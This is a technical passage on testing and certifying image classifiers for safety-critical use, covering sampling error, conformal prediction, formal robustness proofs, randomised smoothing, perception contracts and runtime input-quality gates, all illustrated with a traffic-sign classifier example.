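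Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that developers cannot draw a representative sample of images for most uses of computer vision. They quote an estimate that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, which is too many to list and sample at random. Developers instead choose some categories and fill each with images that are easy to find, which survey researchers call quota sampling. The resulting dataset can differ from the images seen in real use in ways that nobody thought to control.

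They support this with a formula from survey statistics for the error of an estimated accuracy:

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images in the population, n is the number in the sample, and σ² is the variance of the model's correctness, which is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the model gets it right, so it is positive if easy images are more likely to be sampled. With an average ρ² of 0.01, a sample of half the population is only as accurate as a random sample of 100 images, with a typical error of up to five percentage points. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that a population of 10²⁰ images would need a sample of 5 × 10¹⁹. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

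The conclusion about half the population is weaker than it looks, because it assumes ρ² stays at 0.01 whatever the sample size. Under the formula behind it, ρ² can't exceed n/(N − n) in a small sample, which is about 10⁻¹¹ for a billion images out of 10²⁰. In a truly random sample, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so N cancels out and the mean squared error is about σ²/n however many images could exist. The number of possible images therefore doesn't make testing impossible. The more basic point still holds, because without random selection the worst-case error stays the same however many images the testers collect.

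Testers can sample from the process that produces the images without listing every possible image. A carmaker could record journeys by randomly chosen customers and pick moments from them at random. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this approach for some cases. A hospital can test a model on all the X-rays it took in a year, if its X-rays change little from year to year, but the result applies only to that hospital. For the traffic-sign classifier, images from the buyer's test drives support a claim about those drives. Extending the claim to customers' drives requires a further assumption, which the buyer should write down and check.

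If each quality band has its own limit, the test set does not need to have the same share of poor images as occurs on the road, but the images within each band must still be typical of that band.

### Conformal prediction

A binomial test measures how often the classifier's answers are wrong. Conformal prediction instead replaces each answer with a set of possible answers, or an interval if the answer is a number, and makes it large enough to contain the truth at least a chosen share of the time, say 99%. The share of sets or intervals that contain the truth is called the coverage.

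Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version. For the sign classifier it would work like this:

1. Developers train the network on one set of images and put aside another set, the calibration images.
2. For each calibration image, they compute a score for how poorly the network's output fits the truth. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct sign type. For a predicted number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the true value.
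3. They sort the n scores and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted share of misses. With 999 images and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest.
4. For a new image, the component outputs every sign type whose score would be no higher than that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.97, the set contains every sign type that the network gives a probability of at least 3%. A clear image might produce the set {60}, and a blurred one {60, 80}.

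The method works because the new image is like the calibration images. If all 1,000 images come from the same source in random order, the new image's score is equally likely to take any position among them, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This holds for any network, although a bad one needs larger sets.

The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. With 999 calibration images, the threshold's true coverage is below 99% nearly half the time. By the binomial formula, a buyer who wants 95% confidence that the threshold actually used reaches 99% coverage needs the 995th smallest score. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several corrections of this kind. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the tightest needs at least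 29 calibration inputs, while two simpler ones need 170 and 172. The 29 comes from the calculation for a test without errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For 99% coverage, the same calculation again gives 299.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundus Image-based Visual Acuity Assessment with PAC-Guarantees*, used the exact binomial bound to set intervals for a patient's eyesight, predicted from a photograph of the retina. Their target was 70% coverage with 99.999% confidence. With their best network, the intervals covered 71.5% of the test cases. Ordinary conformal prediction had no margin above the target, with average coverage between 69.4% and 70.0%, depending on the network. The intervals were about 3 steps wide on a scale from 0 to 10, but Jang and colleagues wanted about 2 for practical use.

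Choosing the interval width on the same images used for the bound is safe, because widening an interval never turns a hit into a miss. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the minimum q, because raising it may remove mostly images that the classifier reads correctly.

Coverage also differs from a limit on wrong answers. A car can't display "60 or 80", so it would probably show a speed limit only when the set contains a single sign type. If 5,000 of 10,000 sets contain one type, 99% coverage permits 100 misses across all the sets. If those misses all occur among the 5,000, 2% of the displayed speed limits are wrong. A carmaker that uses conformal sets in this way still needs a binomial test of the displayed answers.

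### Why there is no useful guarantee for every input

Average coverage can hide bad results for some inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them, and a driver would prefer one that holds for the image the camera has just taken.

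Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee the coverage at every single input without assumptions about the data. Any method that does so must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that recur with positive probability, such as one of a few fixed codes. A detailed image practically never recurs exactly, so the images testers have already seen can't rule out strange behaviour at the next one, and only an interval that includes everything is safe.

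Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful. They required the coverage to hold in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to keep the miss rate in every such group to at most α is to keep the overall miss rate to at most αδ. For example, if at most 0.05% of all sets miss the truth, a group with 5% of the images has a miss rate of at most 1%, even if all the misses fall in that group. Barber and colleagues proved that when inputs never repeat exactly, no method does essentially better than this, and the crude way leads to very wide intervals.

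One way around these results is to assume something about the data, for example that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Coverage at each input can then become approximately right as the sample grows, but the guarantee depends on the assumption. Without such an assumption, the limits still apply. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) treats them as fundamental and lists similar results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

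The other way is to fix a small number of groups in advance, and quality bands are well suited to this. If developers calibrate each band separately, coverage holds on average within each band without further assumptions about the data. For 99% coverage, each band needs at least 99 calibration images, or 299 for 95% confidence in that coverage. With fewer, the method has to output every sign type. Groups may also overlap, such as "q from 0.6 to 0.7" and "night". For these, Barber and colleagues use the widest interval required by any sufficiently common group that contains the input. This works if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data.

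### Guarantees for each pattern of missing fields

When inputs are records, each pattern of missing fields is a natural group. But ten fields, each either present or missing, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and most will be rare or absent in the calibration data.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, showed that replacing missing values with estimates preserves average coverage but not coverage for each pattern of missing values. In their simulations, coverage fell far below the target when the most informative field was missing. Their remedy is to make the calibration records resemble the new one. If a pump's record arrives without a vibration level, the software takes the calibration records that are complete or lack only the vibration level, deletes that value from them, and then calculates the threshold. A second version keeps every calibration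 record, which avoids running out of data but often gives wider intervals.

They tested both versions on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting blood platelet levels from seven fields. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell short of the 90% target even for patients with complete records, although average coverage was above it. The new methods exceeded 90% coverage for those patients.

The proof assumes that fields go missing completely at random, and that once the full record is known, whether a field is missing gives no further information about the outcome. Both assumptions can fail in practice. For example, a pump that is about to break may shake its vibration sensor loose, so a missing reading can be a sign that the pump is about to fail.

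Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, considered methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − α for every pattern, whatever the data are like. For a pattern with probability P and n training records, the chance that such a method returns an infinitely long interval is at least

1 − α − P × √(n + 1)

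With 10,000 records, a 90% target and a pattern that occurs once in a thousand, the formula gives about 80%. For a pattern that occurs once in a hundred, it gives less than zero and so imposes no limit. The result applies to any group, including quality bands, and is a reason to avoid very rare ones. In simulations, the masking method kept its coverage in many cases where fields were not missing at random. It failed when the missingness itself carried information about the outcome, unless the software could estimate the missing values accurately. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) similarly gives a proof only for fields missing completely at random, but reports good simulation results beyond that.

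Two later methods go further. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) fills in the gaps in the calibration records, deletes the fields that the new record lacks, and then weights each record to correct for the difference between filled-in and real data. This is valid for every pattern and every cause of missing data if the weights are right, but developers have to estimate them. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids filling in the gaps. It proves exact coverage whenever a particular field is missing, averaged over the state of the other fields, and also for each full pattern that occurs in the calibration data. For other patterns the guarantee is only approximate. Part of the allowance for error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of calibration records, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many records.

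### Conformal sets on damaged images

Conformal prediction needs new inputs that resemble the calibration inputs. If developers calibrate on clear images, it can fail badly on poor ones. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) includes such a test on artificially damaged pictures from ImageNet-C, with these results:

| Damage | Strength (of 5) | Sets with the right answer | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
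| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% |

An empty set is at least a sign that something is wrong, and a car could treat it as "no reading". But with medium blur, about 23% of the sets contained only wrong answers.

Other models can return a very long list of answers and still miss the correct one more often than promised. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models trained on images and text, with a coverage target of 90%. At the strongest damage, coverage averaged over noise, blur and compression fell to 87%, 76% and 70% for the three families. The prediction sets also grew, averaging between 146 and 271 classes under strong noise. With a different scoring rule, coverage fell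 to between 15% and 32%.

Calibrating on images like those encountered in use fixes much of this problem. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage failed when medical images came from a different source, but returned after recalibration on 1,000 images from that source. For the sign classifier, this favours a separate threshold for each quality band, calibrated on photographs of real foggy or dark roads.

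Developers may know the kinds of input but not how often each will occur. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier in 100 environments with different mixtures of subgroups. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some environments, while three adaptive methods met it in all of them. Calibrating for the worst subgroup also met the target everywhere, but its coverage was far higher than necessary, which means larger prediction sets.

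Without examples of the new inputs, developers have to assume a limit on how different those inputs can be. Long and colleagues allow a share ρ of the inputs to change in any way, while the scores of the rest may rise by at most η. The developers then raise the coverage target by ρ and add η to the threshold. For 99% coverage and ρ = 0.5%, they would calibrate for 99.5%, which takes at least 598 images at 95% confidence instead of 299. If ρ is 1% or more, the method can guarantee 99% only by listing every sign type. A strict error limit therefore allows very few inputs of an unknown kind, and developers can't tell from clear calibration images how many there will be.

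## Supporting the claim by mathematical proof

A test shows how a network handled the images in a sample, while a proof can also cover images that nobody has made, as long as a formula describes them. Engineers usually start from one clear image whose correct answer they know. They write the degradation as a formula with an adjustable strength, and prove that the network's answer stays correct at every strength up to some limit.

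### A toy proof about contrast

Take an invented classifier that multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive score means "stop sign". The classifier gives a clear image of a stop sign a score of 2 and a plain grey picture −1. Now blend the image with grey at contrast c, where c = 1 leaves the image unchanged and c = 0 leaves only grey. Because the classifier is linear, the score of the blend is the same blend of the two scores:

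2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1

This is positive exactly when c is above 1/3. The proof covers every contrast between 1/3 and 1, including values that testers would be unlikely to try.

Another clear image of a stop sign scores only 0.5. Its blend scores 0.5c − (1 − c) = 1.5c − 1, so the classifier recognises the sign only when c is above 2/3. At a contrast of 0.5, the classifier recognises the first sign but misses the second, although both images have lost the same share of their contrast.

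The proof therefore gives a separate minimum for each image rather than one for the whole component. An image with score s needs c above 1/(1 + s), so an image that scores 0.01 must keep more than 99% of its contrast. To get a single minimum of 2/3 for the whole component, engineers would also have to show that every clear image of a stop sign scores at least 0.5. That claim covers all the stop signs the car will meet, and engineers can only test a sample of them.

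### How tools handle a real network

In a neural network, the score no longer follows a straight line as the contrast falls. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, which puts a kink in the line. With thousands of units, the score can cross zero several times, so an answer can be right, then wrong, then right again.

An exact solver splits the problem into cases according to which units are at zero, and each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Bound propagation is faster. It starts from the range of possible inputs and calculates a range guaranteed to contain each layer's values, but these ranges are often too wide. Suppose c lies between 0 and 1, one unit holds c, another holds 1 − c, and the next layer adds them to get exactly 1. A simple method that tracks the two units' ranges separately bounds the sum only between 0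 and 2. Dividing the range of c into 16 equal pieces and bounding the sum on each piece narrows this to between about 0.94 and 1.06. Because the bounds always contain the true values, the method cannot prove a false claim, though it can fail to prove a true one if the bounds are too wide.

### Haze, contrast and blur

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied an exact solver to images of German speed-limit signs. Their formula for haze of strength ε is

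new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

This is the blend from the toy case, with ε = 1 − c. The solver searches for a strength between 0 and a chosen limit at which some wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds up to that limit. Otherwise it returns an image for which the claim is false.

They also wrote formulas for blur, as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, and for a contrast change that makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker. They tested these two but did not prove the claim for them. The proof is easier for haze because, for a given image, every pixel changes linearly with ε.

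The proofs covered 30 sign images on each of two small networks. For four of the images, these are the lowest haze strengths that caused an error:

| Image | Network 1A | Network 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 15 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

As in the toy case, each image has its own limit. Network 1B reads image 15 through more than three times as much haze as it does image 114. Neither network is better on every image.

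For all 30 signs, ordinary testing found the same limits as the proof. But it missed a range of errors on an image of a truck from another dataset. The network recognised the truck up to a haze strength of about 0.07, then misclassified it as a car, recognised it again at 0.18, and failed once more at 0.365. The test searched for the limit by halving the range at each step, and it never checked below a strength where the network had answered correctly, so it reported 0.365. Trying a few hundred evenly spaced strengths would have found the missed errors with little computation. Proof has a bigger advantage when several things vary at once and testers cannot try every combination.

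The two networks with proofs were right on only 82% and 85% of clear signs. The best network in the study reached 99%, but it was of a larger type that Paterson and colleagues tested without proof. Their tests also show that a high haze limit does not necessarily mean that a network reads signs well. Both networks of the larger type gave the same speed limit when complete haze had turned the image a single flat colour, so signs showing that speed limit seemed almost immune to haze.

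### Larger networks and more realistic damage

Verification tools can handle larger networks than they used to. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and test problems with networks of up to 138 million adjustable values. The traffic-sign networks among them have between 0.9 and 1.8 million.

The damage in these problems is mostly tiny, and typically each pixel may change independently. One problem set deals with real camera movement, but its movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving that a network withstands even small changes is hard. On a standard set of small photographs, one network was right on 83.5% of the clear images, and the winning tool could prove that it stayed right on 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a network trained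 to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, the tool had about 17 minutes per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images.

Such results are of little use for predicting how a network will handle weather. In the haze experiment, both networks had the same proven limit for independent pixel changes on image 114, yet one withstood twice as much haze as the other. Allowing larger pixel changes would not help much, because a range wide enough to include a night-time picture also includes countless images that no camera could produce.

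The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many tools also analyse the component as if it used exact numbers, whereas a computer in a car rounds them, which can matter when two of the component's possible outputs score almost the same. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof that other software can check.

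Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked with more realistic damage. They trained four small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, to steer a simulated car. At points along two roads, they rendered the same camera view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

image at strength s = clear image + s × (damaged image − clear image)

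Bound propagation then calculated a limit on how far the steering could move at any strength from 0 to 1. One calculation covered 133 points on the road, each with its own strength, and took a few minutes. Testing every combination of just ten strengths per point would take 10¹³³ tests. The safety criterion was the average steering error along the road, because a lasting error pushes the car out of its lane.

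On one road, the calculated error of a network trained only in clear weather was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 0.60. The network would have passed a check done only at full strength in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every attempted lap in these conditions. But the car drove at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The calculated error is an average, so it must have missed something, perhaps a short but large error on a bend.

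The blend also only approximates thinner fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas the blend fades the whole picture by the same proportion. A physical fog formula did not solve the problem, because the network reacted far more strongly to its pictures than to the simulator's fog, even though the two looked quite similar. A proof based on the formula would therefore not have applied to the simulated fog. The team had to leave out rain because its random streaks do not fit a blend of two fixed images.

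Other researchers include the process that degrades the input in the proof. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives pixel values directly from the camera's position, and finds that a runway-recognition network is vulnerable to camera movement. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, starts from the sensor manufacturer's blur function. The verification tool could not process that function, so the engineers trained a network to imitate it and verified the two networks together. They judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

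There may be no exact function that describes how weather degrades the input, so a network has to learn this from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is then only as good as that network. For example, the proof does not cover fog with headlights in it if the network never produces such fog.

### Certificates from random changes

Guarantees for large networks are easier to prove if engineers accept ones that hold with high probability. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many randomly changed versions of an image, classifies each, and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of random versions, so it cannot change the answer when a clear majority of them agree.

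*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives the usual formula for the size of change that cannot alter the answer:

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of versions that get the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share that get the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

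Suppose the sign classifier randomly brightens or darkens each image, with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and all 1,000 versions of one image give "60". Then, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.3% of all possible versions would give "60", and r is about 0.25. Any uniform brightness change up to that size leaves the answer at "60", as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. If 100,000 versions all gave "60", r would rise only to about 0.38.

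*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to image changes such as blur, contrast and rotation. The method is simplest when two changes in a row amount to one larger change of the same kind, as with brightness or Gaussian blur. Rotation is harder because the software must estimate pixel values between the original ones, and the proof must bound the resulting error. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the best result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was a certified accuracy of 30.4%, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a certificate covering the whole range. *GSmooth* (2022) added defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes.

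A certified accuracy of 30.4% is far below the 99% that an error limit of 1% requires. Protection is still needed, because random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the same collection from 74.4% to 21.8%.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, so the car would have to classify every image many times. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer may be wrong. A certificate computed for an already blurred image covers further blur but not the sharp original, so it doesn't show that the car would have given the same answer without the blur.

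### Working backwards from the output

The methods so far start with an image and follow it through the network. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that instead starts with a required output and works back to conditions on the input. This would be useful for setting a minimum input quality.

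The idea comes from ordinary software. If a program computes y = 2x + 1 and y must be at least 5, then x must be at least 2. Computer scientists call x ≥ 2 the weakest precondition because it is the loosest condition on the input that ensures the result. DeepInfer applies the same reasoning to each layer, from last to first. The experiments required an output of at least 0.95. If the last layer uses the sigmoid function, the function's input must therefore be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

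A layer combines many inputs, so many combinations of them give the same output. DeepInfer picks one combination by least squares and turns it into a separate limit for each input. For example, if a layer computes y = a − b and y must be at least 2, the least-squares solution is a = 1 and b = −1. If the tool keeps the direction of the inequality, as in the paper's worked example, the conditions become a ≥ 1 and b ≥ −1. The input a = 1, b = 5 meets both but gives y = −4, so the conditions don't guarantee the required output. Even if they did guarantee an output above 0.95, the prediction could still be wrong.

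In operation, DeepInfer uses the conditions as warning signs. It counts how often the data violate each field's condition, compares the counts with the average on validation data, and uses a small decision tree to label the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks, the largest with 2,949 neurons, and four datasets on diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. They report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. This seems to compare totals across networks, and the bank data have by far the most records, so they would have the most violations and wrong predictions even if the two were unrelated.

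For the more accurate networks, DeepInfer recognised 98% of the correct predictions on average. This measure does not count missed errors, so DeepInfer got a perfect score on one credit network by accepting all 200 predictions, including the two wrong ones. On another, it rejected 127 of 200 predictions and caught one of the two errors. The error rate among the 73 accepted predictions was 1.4%, higher than the 1% without any check. DeepInfer may help find suspicious records, but it does not prove a minimum input quality.

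### Perception contracts

Some systems stay safe even if perception is slightly wrong. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and brakes as soon as its camera estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away. If the estimate is never off by more than 4 metres, the true distance is at least 26 metres when the car brakes, and it stops in time. This proof covers the whole system and assumes nothing about the network except that the error in its estimates is limited.

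In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) call such an error limit a perception contract if it has two properties. The first, conformance, means that the perception software stays within the limit in every stated condition. The second, correctness, means that the system stays safe with any estimate within the limit. Correctness can be proved from the equations of motion and control. For conformance, they relied on samples because the perception software was far too complex for verification tools.

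Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them. An algorithm learned an error limit from sampled images and calculated every position the aircraft could reach with errors within that limit. Whenever the aircraft could leave the safe corridor, the algorithm divided the starting positions into smaller groups and removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors. After 12 rounds, all the positions the aircraft could reach were inside the corridor.

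The proof assumes that the perception software always stays within the error limit, but it did so in only 92.4% of about 40,000 samples. Even so, all 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions were safe, although one left the calculated range, and 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions failed. With no failures in 30 landings, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. In a second example, a racing drone, the software stayed within the error limit in only 72.4% of samples, yet all 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions were safe.

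With the sun at certain angles, the landing system worked in fairly dim surrounding light but failed in normal light, because glare hid the key points on the runway. The accepted lighting conditions were therefore more complex than a minimum brightness, which would have accepted the dangerous case and could have rejected a safe one.

Later work still depends on the error limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used a learned limit in simulated driving in different weather. The software used each camera estimate to compute which true situations were possible, then acted on the riskiest. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened the corrected drives by an average of 2.8%. They suggest the other 12 remained because the limit did not fully hold. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100% safety in a small-scale driving task, compared with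 93% for an earlier method, but its guarantee also requires a valid limit on the perception error.

A contract could include input quality directly, for example "if q is at least 0.6, the distance is off by at most 4 metres". The method suits distances and positions better than signs, because reading a sign as 80 instead of 60 is too large an error for a controller to compensate for.

### Why this does not prove the claim about q

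To prove that the sign classifier correctly classifies every image with q of at least 0.6, engineers would have to give a verification tool the set of all such images and the right answer for each. The set can be defined because software computes q. But no formula determines whether an image shows a stop sign, so proofs start from images that people have labelled and cover only those images and their modelled variations.

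Those variations also differ from the damage in the images a car receives. An image with q of 0.65 may combine fog, a wet lens and glare, while the proof covers only uniform haze. As with artificial test images, good results on the modelled damage may not carry over to real damage. Two images with the same q can also have very different limits, as in the toy case, so a proof for one does not cover the other.

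Engineers can still combine proof with sampling. They could draw 3,000 independent images of signs and try to prove for each that the classifier reads it correctly at every haze strength up to 0.3. If they count every image without a proof as an error and find no more than 20, the binomial bound lets them claim with 95% confidence that the classifier is right at every strength up to 0.3 for at least 99% of such images. This claim is stronger than one based on testing a few strengths, because it rules out gaps like the one in the truck image for those 99%. It would be hard to achieve, since a third or more of the images in the 2026 competition had no proof even for small pixel changes, and it would apply only to haze that follows the formula.

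## Checking input quality in operation

The tests and proofs described so far cover only inputs of at least a stated quality, so a car has to check whether each new image reaches that quality. The input gate does this by computing the quality score q. It passes on images that score at least 0.6 and triggers some other response to the rest.

### Where the gate sits

The requirement for the sign classifier defines q on the camera image before any resizing, so the gate has to work on that image too. If the gate runs before the classifier, the classifier doesn't process poor images, but every good image reaches it slightly late. If both run at once, the car avoids this delay and discards the classifier's answer when q is too low.

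A system with several inputs needs several checks. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "data path" for any point where bad data could spoil the result, including input sources, results that one network passes to another, and final outputs. Every check takes computing power, so the paper recommends listing what could go wrong on each path and checking only the paths with a realistic threat. In the invented car, the camera needs a check for dirt and a stored map needs a check on its age.

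Checks on inputs and outputs find different faults. *VEDLIoT* (Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues, 2022) describes an EU research project that develops both. Its input monitors look for errors such as outliers and image noise. For outputs, the device periodically sends an input and its result to a separate service, which can verify the result with its own copy of the network. This can reveal a hardware fault or an attack, but not a sign misread because of fog, since the copy would misread the image in the same way.

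If q wavers between 0.59 and 0.61, the speed limit on the display will flicker on and off. To prevent this, engineers can set the gate to reject images once q falls below the minimum of 0.6 and accept them again only when q reaches 0.65. The gate then rejects a few more good images, but it still accepts none below the minimum.

### What happens after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected input is to get a new one. A border officer can ask a traveller to put a finger on the scanner again, and a car's camera delivers another image within a fraction of a second. A new input helps if the cause is brief, such as a passing wiper. Suppose the gate rejects 13.5% of images. If rejections were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, but mud on the lens makes five in a row almost certain.

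*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists several other responses to lasting faults. The system can switch to a second channel that runs a less effective but safety-proven algorithm. It can also reduce speed, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as stopping at the side of the road.

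Each fallback for poor input has limits. A second sensor helps only if it can do the task in the conditions where the first one failed. Radar can measure distances in fog, but it can't read the number on a sign. Driving at half the speed gives the camera twice as many images of each sign and halves the motion blur for the same exposure time, but it doesn't help with a dirty lens. At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take over, so the gate has to trigger the handover well before the car needs the reading.

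The fallback used for rejected inputs also makes mistakes, and a limit on the error rate for accepted inputs doesn't count them. Suppose the gate accepts 8,650 of 10,000 images, the classifier gets 63 of those wrong, and the car uses a stored map for the other 1,350. If the map is wrong in 5% of those cases, it adds about 67 errors. The error rate for the whole system is then 1.3%, compared with 0.73% for accepted images.

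### The gate's own errors

The gate makes errors only when the car's estimate of q differs from the score defined in the requirement. The two can differ because the car uses a quicker method or because the sensor that supplies the estimate fails.

In the running example, the classifier misreads 0.5% of the 9,000 good images and 20% of the 1,000 poor ones. Suppose the gate wrongly rejects 5% of the good images and wrongly accepts 10% of the poor ones. It then accepts 8,550 good images, with about 43 errors, and 100 poor images, with 20 errors. That makes about 63 errors among 8,650 accepted images, or 0.73%, which is within the 1% limit.

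The table compares this with a worse gate and with worse weather. The gate rejects 5% of the good images in every case.

| Poor images among all | Poor images wrongly accepted | Images accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8,650 | 63 | 0.73% |
| 10% | 30% | 8,850 | 103 | 1.16% |
| 30% | 10% | 6,950 | 93 | 1.34% |

A gate that accepts 30% of the poor images breaks the 1% limit. The original gate also breaks it in a foggy month that raises the share of poor images from 10% to 30%, although neither the gate nor the classifier has changed. To stay within the limit, the gate may accept at most 22.5% of poor images in normal weather and 5.8% in the foggy month. A buyer should therefore set the requirement for the gate using the worst mix of images the car is likely to encounter.

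Wrongly rejecting good images mostly makes the system less available, but it also raises the error rate a little. If the gate rejected half of the good images in normal weather, the error rate would be 0.92% instead of 0.73%, because errors on poor images would make up a larger share of the remaining readings.

The calculation assumes that the classifier misreads 20% of the poor images the gate misses, as it does for poor images in general. The missed images may be easier than average if most of them score just below 0.6. If the classifier misread only 8% of them, the overall error rate would be 0.59%. They may also be harder, since glare could produce sharp edges that raise the estimate of q while hiding the digits on the sign. If the classifier misread half of them, the overall rate would be 1.07%, which is over the limit even in normal weather. Testers should therefore count both the poor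 images that the gate accepts and the classifier's errors on them.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also recommend testing the monitors. They consider this easier than testing a network because a monitor outputs only yes or no. They suggest checking whether it flags artificially altered data. To show with 95% confidence that the gate wrongly accepts at most 5.8% of poor images, testers would need at least 50 independent poor images, and the gate would have to reject every one. At least some of these images should come from real roads. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also advise keeping records during operation so that engineers can later study failures the monitors missed.

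### Including the check in a safety calculation

If a check detects some of a component's failures, the component can fail slightly more often. Kläs and colleagues calculate how much more often for a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, at a confidence level of 99.99%. If testing were the only evidence, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test signs.

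They then allow for use outside the intended scope, for example when a car crosses into France, and count every such case as a failure. The rate of failures without a warning is then at most

f × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − g)

Here f is the upper bound on the failure rate from the test, s is the share of use outside the scope, d is the share of failures within the scope that the check detects, and g is the share of out-of-scope cases that a separate check detects.

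In their example, s is 0.05%. The check detects 85 of about 200 failures in the test. That is 42.5%, but the lower confidence bound is only about 30%, so d is 0.3. They assume that half of the out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany and that satellite positioning detects 99% of these, which makes g 0.495. These are the failure rates that the test could then permit:

| Included in the calculation | Highest permitted f |
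|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% |
| Also the check for failures | 0.21% |
| Also the position check | 0.25% |
| Also 0.1% wrong labels in the test data | 0.15% |

The last row makes the cautious assumption that every wrong label hides a failure. One wrong label in a thousand then cancels the entire benefit of the position check.

Testers can measure d only on failures, and a good component produces few of them. If the test in the example had produced 20 failures and the check had detected 9, the detected share would be 45%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence would be only about 11%. A better component therefore needs a larger test before engineers can rely on the check.

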